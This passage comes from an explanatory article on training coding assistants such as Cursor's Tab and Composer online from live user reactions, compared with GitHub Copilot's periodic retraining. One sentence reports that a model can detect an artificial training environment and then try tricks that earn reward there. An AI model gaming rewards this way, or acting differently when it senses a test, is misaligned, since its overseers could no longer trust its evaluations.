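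None of this identifies which step in an attempt helped. When a task involves more text than Composer can read at once, the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token it produced, including the summaries. Simulation eases this credit assignment problem mainly by providing many attempts.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor built it on. Some of that gain came from further training on code before any reinforcement learning. The gain can't be compared directly with the A/B results, which measure different things on a different model, but it suggests that live training contributes less than the training before it. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which provided the computing infrastructure for running the model during training, calls live training the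 "cherry on top" in the interview with Sequoia Capital.

### What real users add, and what they can't provide

In a simulation, Cursor's engineers decide what counts as a good response, including how heavily to penalize a slow answer or an unclear summary. If they misjudge what developers want, the model learns the same mistake. A language model could play the developer instead, but Jackson and colleagues argue that this unavoidably introduces modelling error. Live training removes that error because the reactions come from the developers the model is supposed to help.

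Another advantage of real sessions is that whatever the model learns, it learns in the setting where people will use it. Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect an artificial environment and then tries tricks that earn reward there.

The argument is sound, but it addresses only the error that comes from modeling the user. Live training doesn't need that model, but it still has to compute the reward from what users do, and an edit staying in the codebase is only a rough sign of what the user thinks of it. Whether live training is an improvement depends on how well the reward measures users' opinions, which is hard to judge without the reward formula.

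With agents, as with completions, a live request produces only one attempt, whereas Dzhulgakov says a model in simulation might try the same task 16 or 128 times. Suppose half of all requests are easy, with a 90% chance of a good reaction, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. With many attempts per request, a success scores about 0.1 above that request's average if it is easy and 0.9 above if it is hard. With one attempt each, the software can compare results only with the overall average of 50%, so both successes score 0.5 above average, and the model gets as much credit for a simple rename as for fixing an obscure bug. These errors cancel out over many requests, but the average squared difference from the average rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the same precision takes roughly 2.8 times as many attempts.

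A second model that estimated the difficulty of each request would recover part of this loss, but Cursor hasn't said whether it has one. It also can't simply rerun the request. Its training platform can copy a running environment, including files and memory, but no developer would react to the extra attempts.

Failed attempts also do more harm with real users than in simulation, because they waste a developer's afternoon rather than some computing time. Cassano adds that people won't use a bad model, so it would receive no feedback to learn from. Cursor therefore teaches the model reasoning and tool use in simulation and gives it to users only once it is good.

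Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer on their own, with users returning every few hours or less often. Reactions would then be less frequent but clearer, because the user would be judging a finished result. But credit assignment would get harder, because each reaction would cover many more steps.

### Labels and hints from the next reply

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a method for training agents on written replies. Unlike Cursor, they publish the formulas and the judge's instructions. They built it around OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files there. But the method applies to any agent that acts and then receives a response, whether a user's message or a tool's output.

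A second language model, the judge, reads the agent's action and the message that follows it. It labels the action 1 if that message suggests success, −1 if it suggests failure and 0 if it is unclear. The judge repeats this several times, and the majority label is used directly as the reward.

Some of the judge's instructions are debatable. The judge must count any request for a change as negative feedback, not as a neutral new instruction. This suits a developer who writes "no, I meant the other file", but it is harsh when the agent has built exactly the page she described and she then decides the button should be blue. The judge must also count a successful tool result as positive, so an agent that opens an irrelevant file without an error would normally earn a 1.

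Judging every action separately solves the credit assignment problem only for mistakes that show up immediately. In the login page example, the unwanted edit succeeds as a tool call, so it would probably be labelled 1. The developer complains after the agent's final summary, so the summary gets the −1.

The method's other part uses the content of the reply. If the user writes that the agent should have checked a file before editing it, the judge can turn this into a hint of one to three sentences. The training software adds the hint to the original prompt and computes how probable each token of the agent's response would have been if the agent had seen it. For each token, the training signal is

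A = log π(token, with the hint) − log π(token, without the hint)

In the first version of the method, the same model supplies both probabilities, so it learns to act without the hint as it would with the hint. The next table gives invented figures for three parts of one response.

| Part of the response | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with an edit | 60% | 15% | −1.39 |
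| Naming the right file | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Offering to run the tests | 10% | 20% | +0.69 |

A single reward of −1 would have made the premature edit, the choice of file and the offer to run the tests all less likely. The hint makes the edit less likely and the offer more likely, and it doesn't affect the choice of file.

A later revision also applies the signal to the few most likely tokens at each point, including those the model didn't generate. Training can then make the agent more likely to read the file first even though it never did so in that session, which a reward for the agent's own actions can't do directly. The revision also caps the size of the signal. In one experiment without the cap, responses kept growing until about half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was used.

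Hints are available only when a reply contains a usable correction, while most replies can get a label. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend adding the two signals.

### Experiments with simulated users

The tests of learning from replies used simulated users instead of real people. In the first version, a language model played a student who used OpenClaw to do school mathematics homework and didn't want the answers to look AI-written. It also played a teacher who wanted specific and friendly comments on the homework. The assistant was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the software updated it after every 16 samples.

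The model that simulated the users also scored how well the assistant's first answer to each problem matched the users' preferences. The average score before training was 0.17.

| Training signal | Score after 8 updates | Score after 16 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints only | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Labels alone achieved little. Hints alone took longer to work, which Wang and colleagues attribute to how few replies yielded a hint. Combining the two was fast and effective. The weak result for labels is the most relevant to designing a training loop for a coding agent, because a "happy or sad" score is much closer to a label than to a hint. But labels may just need more data, since this test used only 256 samples (16 updates of 16 samples each) and Cursor's batches are far larger.

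The scores are also weak evidence of competence. The assistant learned to provide the tone and detail that the simulated users wanted. One comment on a correct answer went from "Correct. Well done!" to several sentences of praise for each step of the calculation. The same model simulated the users and did the grading, so some of the gain may reflect that model's particular preferences.

The revised version uses the larger model Qwen3-32B to simulate three users, a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, and measures how many sessions the assistant needs to adapt. An assistant that learned from all three at once needed 10.3 sessions, compared with 15.0 when it learned from each separately. This is encouraging for products like Composer, where one set of weights serves everybody, although the three users' wishes were largely compatible. If the count is per user, the shared assistant had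 learned from about 31 sessions in total, so it may have adapted sooner because it had more data.

Wang and colleagues also trained agents on software tasks, but the feedback in those tasks came from tests and other program output. In two other kinds of task, they compared training on the final result alone with training on the final result plus a label for each step. Adding step labels raised the score of an agent that solved mathematics problems with tools from 0.17 to 0.30. The score of an agent that operated graphical programs rose from 0.31 to 0.33 on its training tasks. The paper's first version includes no such comparison for software engineering, so it doesn't show that either kind of feedback from users makes an agent write better code.

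### Hints at the faulty step

Composer 2.5 learned from similar hints, but in a different place. In Cursor's example, an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The invalid call hardly affects the final reward, so training on that reward alone would correct the behavior very slowly, as with the mistake that took 24,000 sessions to detect.

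Cursor goes back to the turn where the model made the mistake and inserts a short hint, such as a reminder listing the available tools. With the hint in its context, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid replacement a higher one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only. The ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt. Cursor also used the technique for coding style and communication.

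OpenClaw-RL attaches a hint to the response that came just before the user's reply, whereas Cursor can place one anywhere in the attempt. For the unwanted change to the login page, the hint could be a reminder to leave unrelated files alone, placed at the point of the edit. This requires finding the right place, which is easy for a tool error and harder for a vague complaint. The hint must also change the model's probabilities, because otherwise the model has nothing to learn from it.

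Cursor describes these hints as part of its main training run and doesn't say that any of them came from users' replies. It hasn't published results comparing training with and without the hints, so their contribution to Composer 2.5 is unknown.

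## How fast do these loops run, and what sets the limit?

Cursor has published one cycle time for each of its two loops. In September 2025, Jain wrote that it took 1.5 to 2 hours to give users a new Tab checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues put the whole cycle for Composer at about five hours. If the cycles ran continuously, Cursor could update Tab 12 to 16 times a day and Composer about five times a day.

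Those numbers are upper limits. Cursor has not said how many updates it actually shipped, and "as often as every five hours" describes the best case. Composer checkpoints that do badly in evaluations don't reach users. The two cycle times also cover different steps. For Tab, Jain mentions only rollout and data collection, so if computing the update took another half-hour, the limit would drop to about 10 to 12 updates a day.

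In Sequoia Capital's interview, recorded shortly after the release of Composer 2, Cassano said that Cursor shipped a new version "every few hours" and was trying to shorten the cycle. Neither Cursor nor SpaceX seems to have given a more recent number. Their named releases have also come quickly. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) appeared in August, only a month after the Grok 4.5 announcement, but a monthly release can happen without a live loop.

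### Where the hours go

The table shows what Cursor and Fireworks AI have disclosed about how long each stage of Composer's cycle takes.

| Stage | Published duration |
|---|---|
| Deployment | Usually under a minute to send the new weights, plus a pause of about 30 seconds to load them |
| Waiting for a reaction | Under an hour from the suggested edit |
| Collecting enough data | None, but the amount is billions of tokens |
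| Computing the update | None for the live loop; 5 to 15 minutes per step in simulated training |
| Evaluation | None |

The deployment times also come from simulated training, but Cassano says the live loop uses the same technology to move the weights. The model is about a terabyte, which would be slow to copy to servers on another continent every few minutes. Dzhulgakov says one training step leaves many of the weights unchanged, so the system sends only the differences, which might be 20 times smaller. Moving the model therefore takes minutes of the cycle at most.

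Evaluation probably takes longer. Agent sessions in Composer's simulated training run for five to ten minutes or more, and a test made of similar tasks takes at least as long as its slowest task, even if Cursor runs them all at once. Cassano says each live step has to be very large, so computing a live update may also take longer than a simulated training step. Even so, collecting data is the step most likely to take up the bulk of the five hours. Cassano says the live loop leaves the GPUs (the chips that do the training) idle for a long time.

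This idle time results from using only reactions to the current checkpoint. Suppose collection takes three hours and the update and evaluation take two. The training chips are idle for the first three hours. During the last two, users keep working with the old checkpoint, and their reactions come too late for the update. If Cursor uses only fresh data, it has to discard two-fifths of the reactions.

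In simulated training, Cursor avoids the problem by continuously producing new attempts on some servers while updating the weights on others, so an attempt may come from a model that is a few steps old. Dzhulgakov thinks this might reduce learning by a few percent, which Cursor more than makes up for by keeping all its chips busy. The live loop gives up that efficiency. Cassano calls it "fully on policy", a slightly stronger claim than Jackson and colleagues make.

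Short loops are much easier to run for Tab, because it is a very small model, so each update takes less compute, and its users react within seconds. At 400 million requests a day, it receives an average of 25 million in 1.5 hours and 33 million in two. Only some requests lead to a suggestion, and Cursor hasn't said how many. If one in ten did, each cycle would still provide around three million reactions.

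Any cycle shorter than a day samples only the developers who are awake at the time. A batch collected during the European morning will contain few reactions from California, while one collected eight hours later will contain many. If the two groups work in different programming languages or accept suggestions at different rates, successive updates will pull the model in slightly different directions. Cursor could correct for this by mixing data from different hours, but some of the data would then come from older checkpoints. It hasn't said how it handles the problem.

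### How much data is enough?

The A/B test of Composer 1.5 gives some idea of how many reactions Cursor needs. Suppose 80% of the old version's edits persist, and the new version raises this by the reported 2.28%, to 81.8%. A common rule of thumb for the number of edits needed in each arm of the test (the group of users who receive one version) is

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.01824, n is about 7,700. A test of this size would detect a real difference four times out of five, and would report a difference that didn't exist one time in twenty. A more exact formula gives about 7,300. If Cursor meant that persistence rose by 2.28 percentage points instead, the rule of thumb gives about 4,900.

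That is not many for a product of Cursor's size, but the formula assumes that the edits are independent, and edits by the same developer aren't. One developer may rewrite nearly everything an agent produces while another hardly ever touches it, so ten edits from one developer provide much less information than ten edits from ten developers. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of edits per developer and r is the correlation between edits by the same developer. With ten edits per developer and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so each arm needs about 21,500 edits from about 2,150 developers.

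Measuring the effect of a single update is far harder. If the 2.28% improvement was the sum of 20 equal updates, each raised persistence by about 0.09 percentage points. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting an effect a twentieth of the size takes 400 times as much data, or about 3 million independent edits in each arm. At one edit and 20,000 tokens per session, that is more than 60 billion tokens per arm, while Cursor collects "billions" in a whole cycle. So Cursor probably can't tell from users' reactions whether a particular five-hour update helped. Its evaluations can catch a checkpoint that is clearly worse, and an A/B test can measure the combined effect of many updates.

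Training can make progress without that knowledge. If each update moves the model in the right direction on average, the improvements add up in proportion to the number of updates, while independent random errors partly cancel and grow only with its square root. For example, if the typical error in an update is 1 unit and the useful part is 0.2 units, then after 100 updates the useful parts add up to 20 units and the errors to about 10. The series as a whole would be a clear improvement, even though any single update would look like noise.

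The random error in an update shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so collecting data for twice as long reduces the error by only about 30%, and halving it takes four times as long. Composer needs large batches, which sets a minimum collection time for any given number of users. A company with fewer users would have to wait longer for the same batch, or accept noisier updates and take smaller steps.

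### Waiting for slow reactions

A developer might spend 40 minutes reading a long edit before accepting it. If the training software stops waiting after half an hour, it needs a rule for how to count the missing response. RLinf's rule for completions, which counts ten seconds without a response as a rejection, raises the same problem on a shorter timescale.

Suppose developers eventually accept 80% of short edits and 80% of long ones. They react to every short edit within minutes and reject bad long edits quickly, but they take more than 30 minutes to review half of the good long ones. The table shows the accept rate the software would calculate after 30 minutes.

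| | True accept rate | If silence counts as rejection | If the software ignores silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short edits | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Long edits | 80% | 40% | 67% |

Ignoring the unanswered edits reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because the missing reactions are all acceptances. Either rule would train the model to prefer short edits, although developers like short and long edits equally. A larger batch wouldn't help, since every batch has the same error. The software could record a provisional rejection and reverse it if an acceptance arrives, but by then the correction might apply to an older checkpoint.

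The simplest solution is to wait for late reactions. This lengthens the cycle less than one might expect, because thousands of developers review edits at the same time. If nearly all reactions arrive within an hour, as Jackson and colleagues report for Composer, Cursor can stop adding new edits to the batch and wait another hour for the last reactions, which fits into a five-hour cycle. The wait would fit much less well into Tab's cycle, but Tab doesn't need it.

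Longer tasks will delay feedback. If an agent works for four hours and the user looks at the result an hour later, Cursor can't start computing an update until five hours after the task began. Cassano says that Cursor was shortening the cycle for stability while it looked for the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. Later models have moved towards longer tasks. Cursor says that Grok 4.7, which it trained with SpaceX's AI business, had a longer reinforcement learning run weighted towards problems that take many hours. That doesn't show that Grok 4.7 learns from live reactions, but a loop built around such a model would often have to wait most of a day for them. Waiting for pull requests to be merged, which can take weeks, would make the loop slower still.

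### Using reactions to an older model

A company that doesn't want to wait can ship new checkpoints on schedule and use late reactions when they arrive. Those reactions are to an older checkpoint's suggestions, so the software has to correct for the difference by importance weighting, which means reweighting them by the ratio of new to old probabilities, as with suggestions A and B earlier.

For example, suppose an older checkpoint ran the tests before editing in 10% of sessions and started editing immediately in the other 90%. The current checkpoint does each in half of its sessions. Users were satisfied with 80% of the old sessions that began with tests and 60% of the others. The company has 1,000 old sessions and wants to use them to estimate how often users would be satisfied with the current checkpoint.

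| First action | Old sessions | Satisfied users | Weight | Weighted sessions | Weighted satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 100 | 80 | 5 | 500 | 400 |
| Start editing | 900 | 540 | 0.56 | 500 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | | 1,000 | 700 |

The raw data gives a satisfaction rate of 62%, and the weighted data gives the correct 70%. But 100 of the 1,000 sessions carry half the total weight. If five of those 100 users had been dissatisfied instead of satisfied, the estimate would fall by 2.5 percentage points, whereas five such changes among the other 900 would lower it by less than 0.3. A standard measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 360, so the 1,000 stale sessions give an estimate about as precise as 360 fresh ones would.

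Capping the weights reduces the estimate's variance but biases it. With a cap of 2, the effective sample size rises to about 720, but the estimate becomes 66%, between the raw figure and the correct one. PPO makes a similar trade-off when it clips the same ratio.

Agents make this much worse, because the weight for a whole session is the product of the weights for all its actions. Dzhulgakov gives 50 turns as a typical session length. If the current model is just 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded action, the session's weight is 1.1 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 117. If it is 10% less likely each time, the weight is about 0.005. After a few updates, a handful of sessions could dominate the batch. This is a good reason to keep the data fresh, even if that leaves expensive chips idle. Another reason, from Jackson and colleagues, is that off-policy training makes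 the model more likely to take a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Even perfectly fresh data can need a small correction. The servers that run the model for users and the software that trains it should compute the same probability for any given token, but Cassano says the values often differ slightly and sometimes a lot. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. Composer's base model amplifies these differences because it is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. Each layer scores 384 experts and uses the eight with the highest scores. A rounding difference can change which expert comes eighth, and training would then adjust an expert that had no role in producing the token. Cursor and Fireworks AI solved this by recording which experts the servers used and passing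 the list to the training software.

### Faster loops in advertising and recommendation

Five hours is slow by the standards of recommendation systems, which choose the videos, products or advertisements a person sees. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that sends some of what it has learned to its live models every few minutes.

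Monolith can do this because most of its parameters are stored in separate lists of numbers, one for each user or item, and the system sends only the lists that changed since the last update. If 100,000 lists change in a minute, it sends about 400 megabytes, although the whole model usually takes up several terabytes. The network that all users share changes more slowly, so ByteDance updates it once a day, at a low-traffic time such as midnight. This shared network is the part that most resembles Composer's weights, and ByteDance's published interval for updating it is longer than Cursor's.

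Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of advertising data to test how much the interval matters. They trained a model on the first five days and simulated live updates over the last two. They measured the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen ad that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked.

| Time between updates | With live updates | Without live updates |
|---|---|---|
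| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours gave about two-thirds of the improvement seen with half-hourly updates, and going from one hour to 30 minutes added almost nothing. In a week-long A/B test on a ByteDance advertising model, live updates improved the measure by 14% to 18% on each day. Liu and colleagues don't explain why this gain was so much larger than in the simulation.

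The results don't carry over directly to coding assistants, because recommendation systems need fresh data for a different reason. Liu and colleagues want frequent updates because people's interests can change from one minute to the next, whereas they say language patterns barely change over centuries. Programming falls in between, since libraries change every few months. A coding loop needs fresh data mainly because the model has changed. A click is a valid training example for a click predictor regardless of which model chose the ad, so the predictor can learn from it without the weights in the example above.

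The same difference makes late reactions easier for Monolith to handle. A shopper may take several days to buy a recommended item, so Monolith stores a description of the original situation on disk and matches it to the eventual purchase. The match produces an ordinary training example, even though the model has changed many times since the recommendation.

Frequent updates from user behaviour were therefore well established before Cursor described its loops. Cursor extended the practice by using reinforcement learning to update the shared weights of models that write code and, in Composer's case, run commands for the user. Monolith's new parameters take effect as soon as they reach the live servers, and a bad update might lead it to recommend a video that doesn't interest the user. Cursor spends part of each cycle on evaluation because a bad Composer checkpoint could break a developer's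 project.

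## How do they differ from periodic retraining?

According to Jain, most companies train language models on fixed datasets or on the judgments of paid labelers, and give users a new model every few months rather than several times a day. GitHub has described using this slower approach for Copilot. Its engineers use reinforcement learning, A/B tests and records of how developers edit, much as Cursor does, but they finish and test a model before most users see it, and it then stays the same until the next release. A company can also leave the model unchanged and just hide its worst suggestions.

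### Filters that leave the model unchanged

Copilot's 2022 filter, with its 15% cut-off, was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. One of its inputs was the last few characters before the cursor, but a formula this simple can't take in the rest of the file. Two half-written lines with the same inputs got the same score, even if the surrounding code made one of them easy to finish. Jain gives this limitation as the reason for training Tab itself to stay silent, since the Tab model already represents the code in detail. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) announced a more sophisticated filter that took account of more of the developer's context and habits.

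JetBrains, which makes programming editors, has tested such filters on live users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes two small models that work alongside the company's completion model. The trigger model decides whether to request a completion and has 120 inputs, such as typing speed. The filter model decides whether to show the finished completion and has a few hundred more inputs, some of them about the completion itself. Both are collections of decision trees trained on past reactions, with accepted completions as positive examples and ignored or rejected ones as negative examples.

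Only 31% of requests to these models led to a completion on the screen, and developers accepted only 31% of the completions they saw, so about nine requests in ten produced no accepted code. The table shows the A/B test results. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| | Filter, Java | Filter, Python | Filter, Kotlin | Trigger, Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the two groups | 151 and 127 | 111 and 94 | 95 and 62 | 1,740 and 1,771 |
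| Accept rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% | +2.7% |
| Share of suggestions that users cancelled | −36.7% | −15.5%* | −35.0%* | −4.5% |
| Share of all code that came from completions | −9.6%* | −14.0%* | −13.9%* | −2.4% |

The JetBrains filter raised the accept rate by more than the 28% that Cursor reported for Tab, although the model that wrote the code did not change. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the JetBrains filter also applied fixed rules, such as hiding code that wouldn't compile, and Tab's previous model may already have held back many weak suggestions. Still, a higher accept rate alone is not evidence that online training works better than a filter.

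The last row shows that the share of code that came from completions fell in all three languages. None of the falls is significant by itself, but de Moor and colleagues saw the same pattern in logged data. A filter can only remove suggestions, including some that developers would have accepted. Retraining can also replace them with better ones, which may be why the number of accepted Tab suggestions seems to have held steady.

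### How GitHub trains and releases its models

GitHub's *The road to better completions*, from October 2025, describes three stages of training for Copilot's completion model. GitHub first trained a general model further on nearly 10 million repositories in more than 600 languages, to teach it current libraries. It then trained the model on artificial examples of filling a gap in the middle of a file. Chat models do this badly, often repeating the code before the cursor or overwriting the code after it. Finally, GitHub used reinforcement learning to reward code that compiles, stays on task and saves the developer effort.

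GitHub tests a finished model by inserting its completions into real projects and running those projects' own tests. Another language model scores the completions, and GitHub's own developers compare models in their daily work, with help from experts in particular languages. Finally, GitHub runs an A/B test on users and releases the model only if it finds statistically significant improvements. Compared with its predecessor, the October 2025 model had a 12% higher accept rate and produced 20% more characters that users accepted and kept. GitHub uses users' reactions to decide whether to release a model, but doesn't list them among the rewards used to train it.

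The next-edit model also went through reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model as the grader. In November 2025, GitHub published A/B results for the model's three releases that year, each compared with the version in use at the time. The last column below multiplies the first two changes to estimate the change in total accepted suggestions, assuming both versions had equal opportunities to suggest something. The table also includes Tab.

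| Release | Suggestions shown | Accept rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Like Tab, GitHub's November release cut the number of suggestions by more than a fifth and raised the accept rate by more than a quarter, but GitHub didn't update the model on live reactions every few hours. The table can't show which method is better, because the companies reported their own figures and their products and starting points differ. It does show that a company can get this kind of result without an online loop. Cursor may have needed less time or money to get its result, but it hasn't published figures for either.

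GitHub's approach was slow. It trains dozens of candidate models a month, and over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty without finding one good enough to replace the May model. Its users therefore had the same next-edit model for about six months, during which a loop as fast as Tab's could run more than 2,000 cycles. However, none of the failed candidates became the model that most people used.

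### Gaps in a fixed log

GitHub's first attempt at a next-edit model failed because it was trained on pull requests. These show finished changes, but not the order in which the developer made them, the attempts they abandoned, or the many moments when no edit was needed. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded editing sessions from employee volunteers, and found that a small, carefully selected set of recordings worked better than a larger one.

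A log of reactions has a different gap, because it covers only the suggestions the old product showed. In the penguin program, the best suggestion was `Fish`, but the developer saw `FastingPenguin` because, as Visual Studio Code's engineers explain, the old version of Copilot always called the completion model first. If she rejected it, the log would contain evidence that `FastingPenguin` was wrong but none about `Fish`. Ten million more records from the same product would have the same gap if the product always handled such cases this way.

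JetBrains ran into this problem with its filters. If a filter hides nearly all suggestions inside comments, for example, the log contains almost no reactions to them, and a new filter trained on that log can't learn that the completion model has since become good at writing comments. JetBrains therefore has to switch off the existing filter to collect unbiased training data. But de Moor and colleagues say that this makes the product much worse for the users affected, so they had far less data for the filter than for the trigger.

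A fixed log can also mislead because developers respond to the new system. JetBrains set its trigger model to block about 20% of requests, but the number of completions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. For both figures to hold, users must have created about 8% more requests than before (86.2 is 80% of about 108). A developer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, and each further keystroke may create another request. Replaying old logs can't reproduce this, because the old requests stay the same whatever the trigger does. This example is uncertain, because de Moor and colleagues mark the 13.8% fall as statistically significant in their results but write elsewhere that the trigger did not significantly reduce the number of completions.

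An online loop fills these gaps if the model tries the new kind of suggestion, since reactions to it arrive within hours. Companies that train on fixed data need a substitute for the missing reactions, such as the developer's own next step. *Building Long-Distance Next Edit Suggestions* (Duvvur, Mittal and Simmonds, 2026) describes a Copilot model that predicts where in a file the developer will want to edit next. The team trained it on recorded editing sessions, treating each cursor movement as an example. In an A/B test, developers wrote 23% more code through next-edit suggestions, but they rejected distant suggestions more often than nearby ones. The team then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for predicting a place close to where the developer's cursor went. The improved model further increased the amount of code written through these suggestions and lowered the rejection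 rate.

But this reward is accurate only if the developer went to the right place. If she changes a function and forgets to update a call 200 lines below, a suggestion to jump there would be very useful, yet the training would penalize it because she never went there. If she had been shown the suggestion live, she could have accepted it.

Another substitute is a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which outputs people will prefer. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes one trained on records of each change developers made to the text, and of the state of the editor and the project at regular intervals. The company then trained its completion model to get high scores from the reward model. Since the reward model can score any completion, the training isn't restricted to completions developers have seen, but the scores for unfamiliar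 kinds of completion are guesses.

Augment Code says the method helped as much as doubling the size of the model or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, although in its chart caption it gives the data figure as double. It measured accuracy on an internal benchmark and reports no A/B test on users, so it is hard to know how much the guesses hurt performance.

### Versions, faults and rollback

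The two approaches also place different demands on the people who run the model. The table compares typical cases, and a company could do better or worse.

| | Online loop | Periodic retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Freshness | Learns from reactions a few hours old | May rely on data many months old |
| Version in use | Can change several times in a working day | Has a name and stays fixed |
| Testing before release | Only what fits into the cycle | Can include weeks of A/B tests |
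| Finding the cause of a fault | Many small updates to search | One release to compare with the last |
| Rollback | Training may bring the fault back | Restores a model with a long record of use |

An online loop's fresher data is less of an advantage when the model needs to learn a fact. If a library renames a function, the loop can teach the model the new name only after the model has tried it and users have accepted it. Training on recent code, as GitHub does before its other stages, teaches the name directly. A loop is better suited to changes in behaviour, such as making fewer suggestions in a situation where they have started to annoy people.

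Faults are easiest to trace when the company has made one large change, and a sudden failure after a known change is relatively simple to repair. For example, Copilot users stopped receiving next-edit suggestions on 17 June 2026. GitHub's *Disruption with Copilot next edit suggestions* (2026) attributes this to a configuration change that caused the routing software to treat every server for these suggestions as invalid. The model wasn't at fault, and GitHub deployed a correction about two hours after the trouble began.

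In an online loop, a team might notice that the agent started deleting comments at some point in the 50 updates since anyone last checked. If one update caused the problem, the team can find it by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the range that doesn't contain the change, and repeating, which takes about six tests. This works only if the team saved the checkpoints, and it fails if each update made the model slightly more likely to delete comments, because then there is no single update to find.

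Rolling back an online loop is also less final. The company can restore an earlier checkpoint within minutes, but if the reward favours deleting comments, further training will teach the model the habit again. The company would have to correct the reward too, and would lose anything useful the model had learned since that checkpoint. A faulty release trained on fixed data has similar problems, except that the old model doesn't change while engineers look for the cause.

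A company can combine the two approaches by running a loop on some of its users for a few weeks, freezing the resulting model and testing it as thoroughly as GitHub tests a release. Jain announced that a new Tab model had become Cursor's default, which would fit this arrangement, but didn't say whether Cursor had developed the model this way.

### Small losses that add up

Small losses from frequent updates can add up to a serious one. If each update lowers the model's score on some ability by 0.2% of its current value, 50 updates lower it by about 9.5% (1 − 0.998⁵⁰). At five updates a day, this happens in ten days. A rule that blocks any checkpoint scoring more than 1% below its predecessor would allow all 50 updates.

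One remedy is to compare each checkpoint with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. The loss would then exceed 1% at the sixth update, but the test has to be precise enough to detect it. On a test of 1,000 coding tasks where the original model succeeds 60% of the time, chance alone typically moves the difference between the two models' success rates by about 2.2 percentage points if their results are independent. The first update lowers the success rate by 0.12 points, which is too little to detect, and the first six together lower it by about 0.7. The loss reaches twice the typical chance difference only after about 38 updates, or nearly eight days. Giving both models the same tasks or using more tasks makes the comparison more precise.

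Another remedy is to keep a small group of users on an old checkpoint and compare their reactions with everyone else's every week or two. This can catch losses that the coding tasks don't cover. But these users get an older model, and their reactions can't serve as fresh data for the loop. Cursor has not said whether it keeps such a group.

Small losses could also build up under periodic retraining, since GitHub compared each next-edit release with the model in production. But GitHub made only three major releases in 2025, and three losses of 0.2% come to 0.6%. At that rate, 50 releases would take about 17 years. Each release also went through far more testing than a company can fit into a few hours.

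### Does online training forget less?

Training a model on one task often makes it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. For example, a completion model that learns from many reactions to Python code might become worse at SQL. A loop that trains the same weights every day seems especially vulnerable to this, but some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than other methods.

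Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. They ran experiments on language models and on models for controlling robots. When the two methods reached similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved the model's earlier abilities significantly better. The amount of forgetting depended on how far training had moved the model's behaviour on the new task from that of the original model. They measured this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which one can write as

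D = Σ π_new(a) · log(π_new(a) / π_old(a))

where the sum is over the possible outputs a, and π_old and π_new are their probabilities before and after training. The divergence is 0 if nothing has changed, and it is large if the new model often does things that the old one almost never did.

A small example shows why the training method affects the distance. Suppose there are two equally good ways to complete a piece of code. The original model writes the first 30% of the time, the second 1% of the time, and something wrong otherwise. Reinforcement learning with samples from the current model initially rewards the first solution thirty times as often as the second, so the model will probably settle on it. If it ends up always writing the first solution, the divergence is log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward whichever solution the examples use. If they all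 use the second and the model learns to always write it, the divergence is log(1/0.01), or about 4.6. Both models solve the task, but the supervised one has changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues call this preference for nearby solutions "RL's Razor" and also support it with a theoretical argument.

This is a reason to prefer Cursor's method to supervised training on a log of accepted suggestions, but a weaker reason to prefer it to GitHub's. GitHub's next-edit model also learned from scores for its own suggestions, which came from a grader. The explanation in *RL's Razor* depends on whether the model being trained produced the samples, not on whether live users supplied the scores, so periodic retraining with reinforcement learning should get much of the same benefit.

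It also isn't clear how well the result holds over hundreds of updates. A loop measures success by what its users are doing that week, and each update starts from the last checkpoint rather than the original model. Even if each update makes only the smallest change it needs, the changes can add up to a large one, as in the calculation with 0.2% losses. A preference for nearby solutions also doesn't help if the reward favours a bad habit close to what the model already does.

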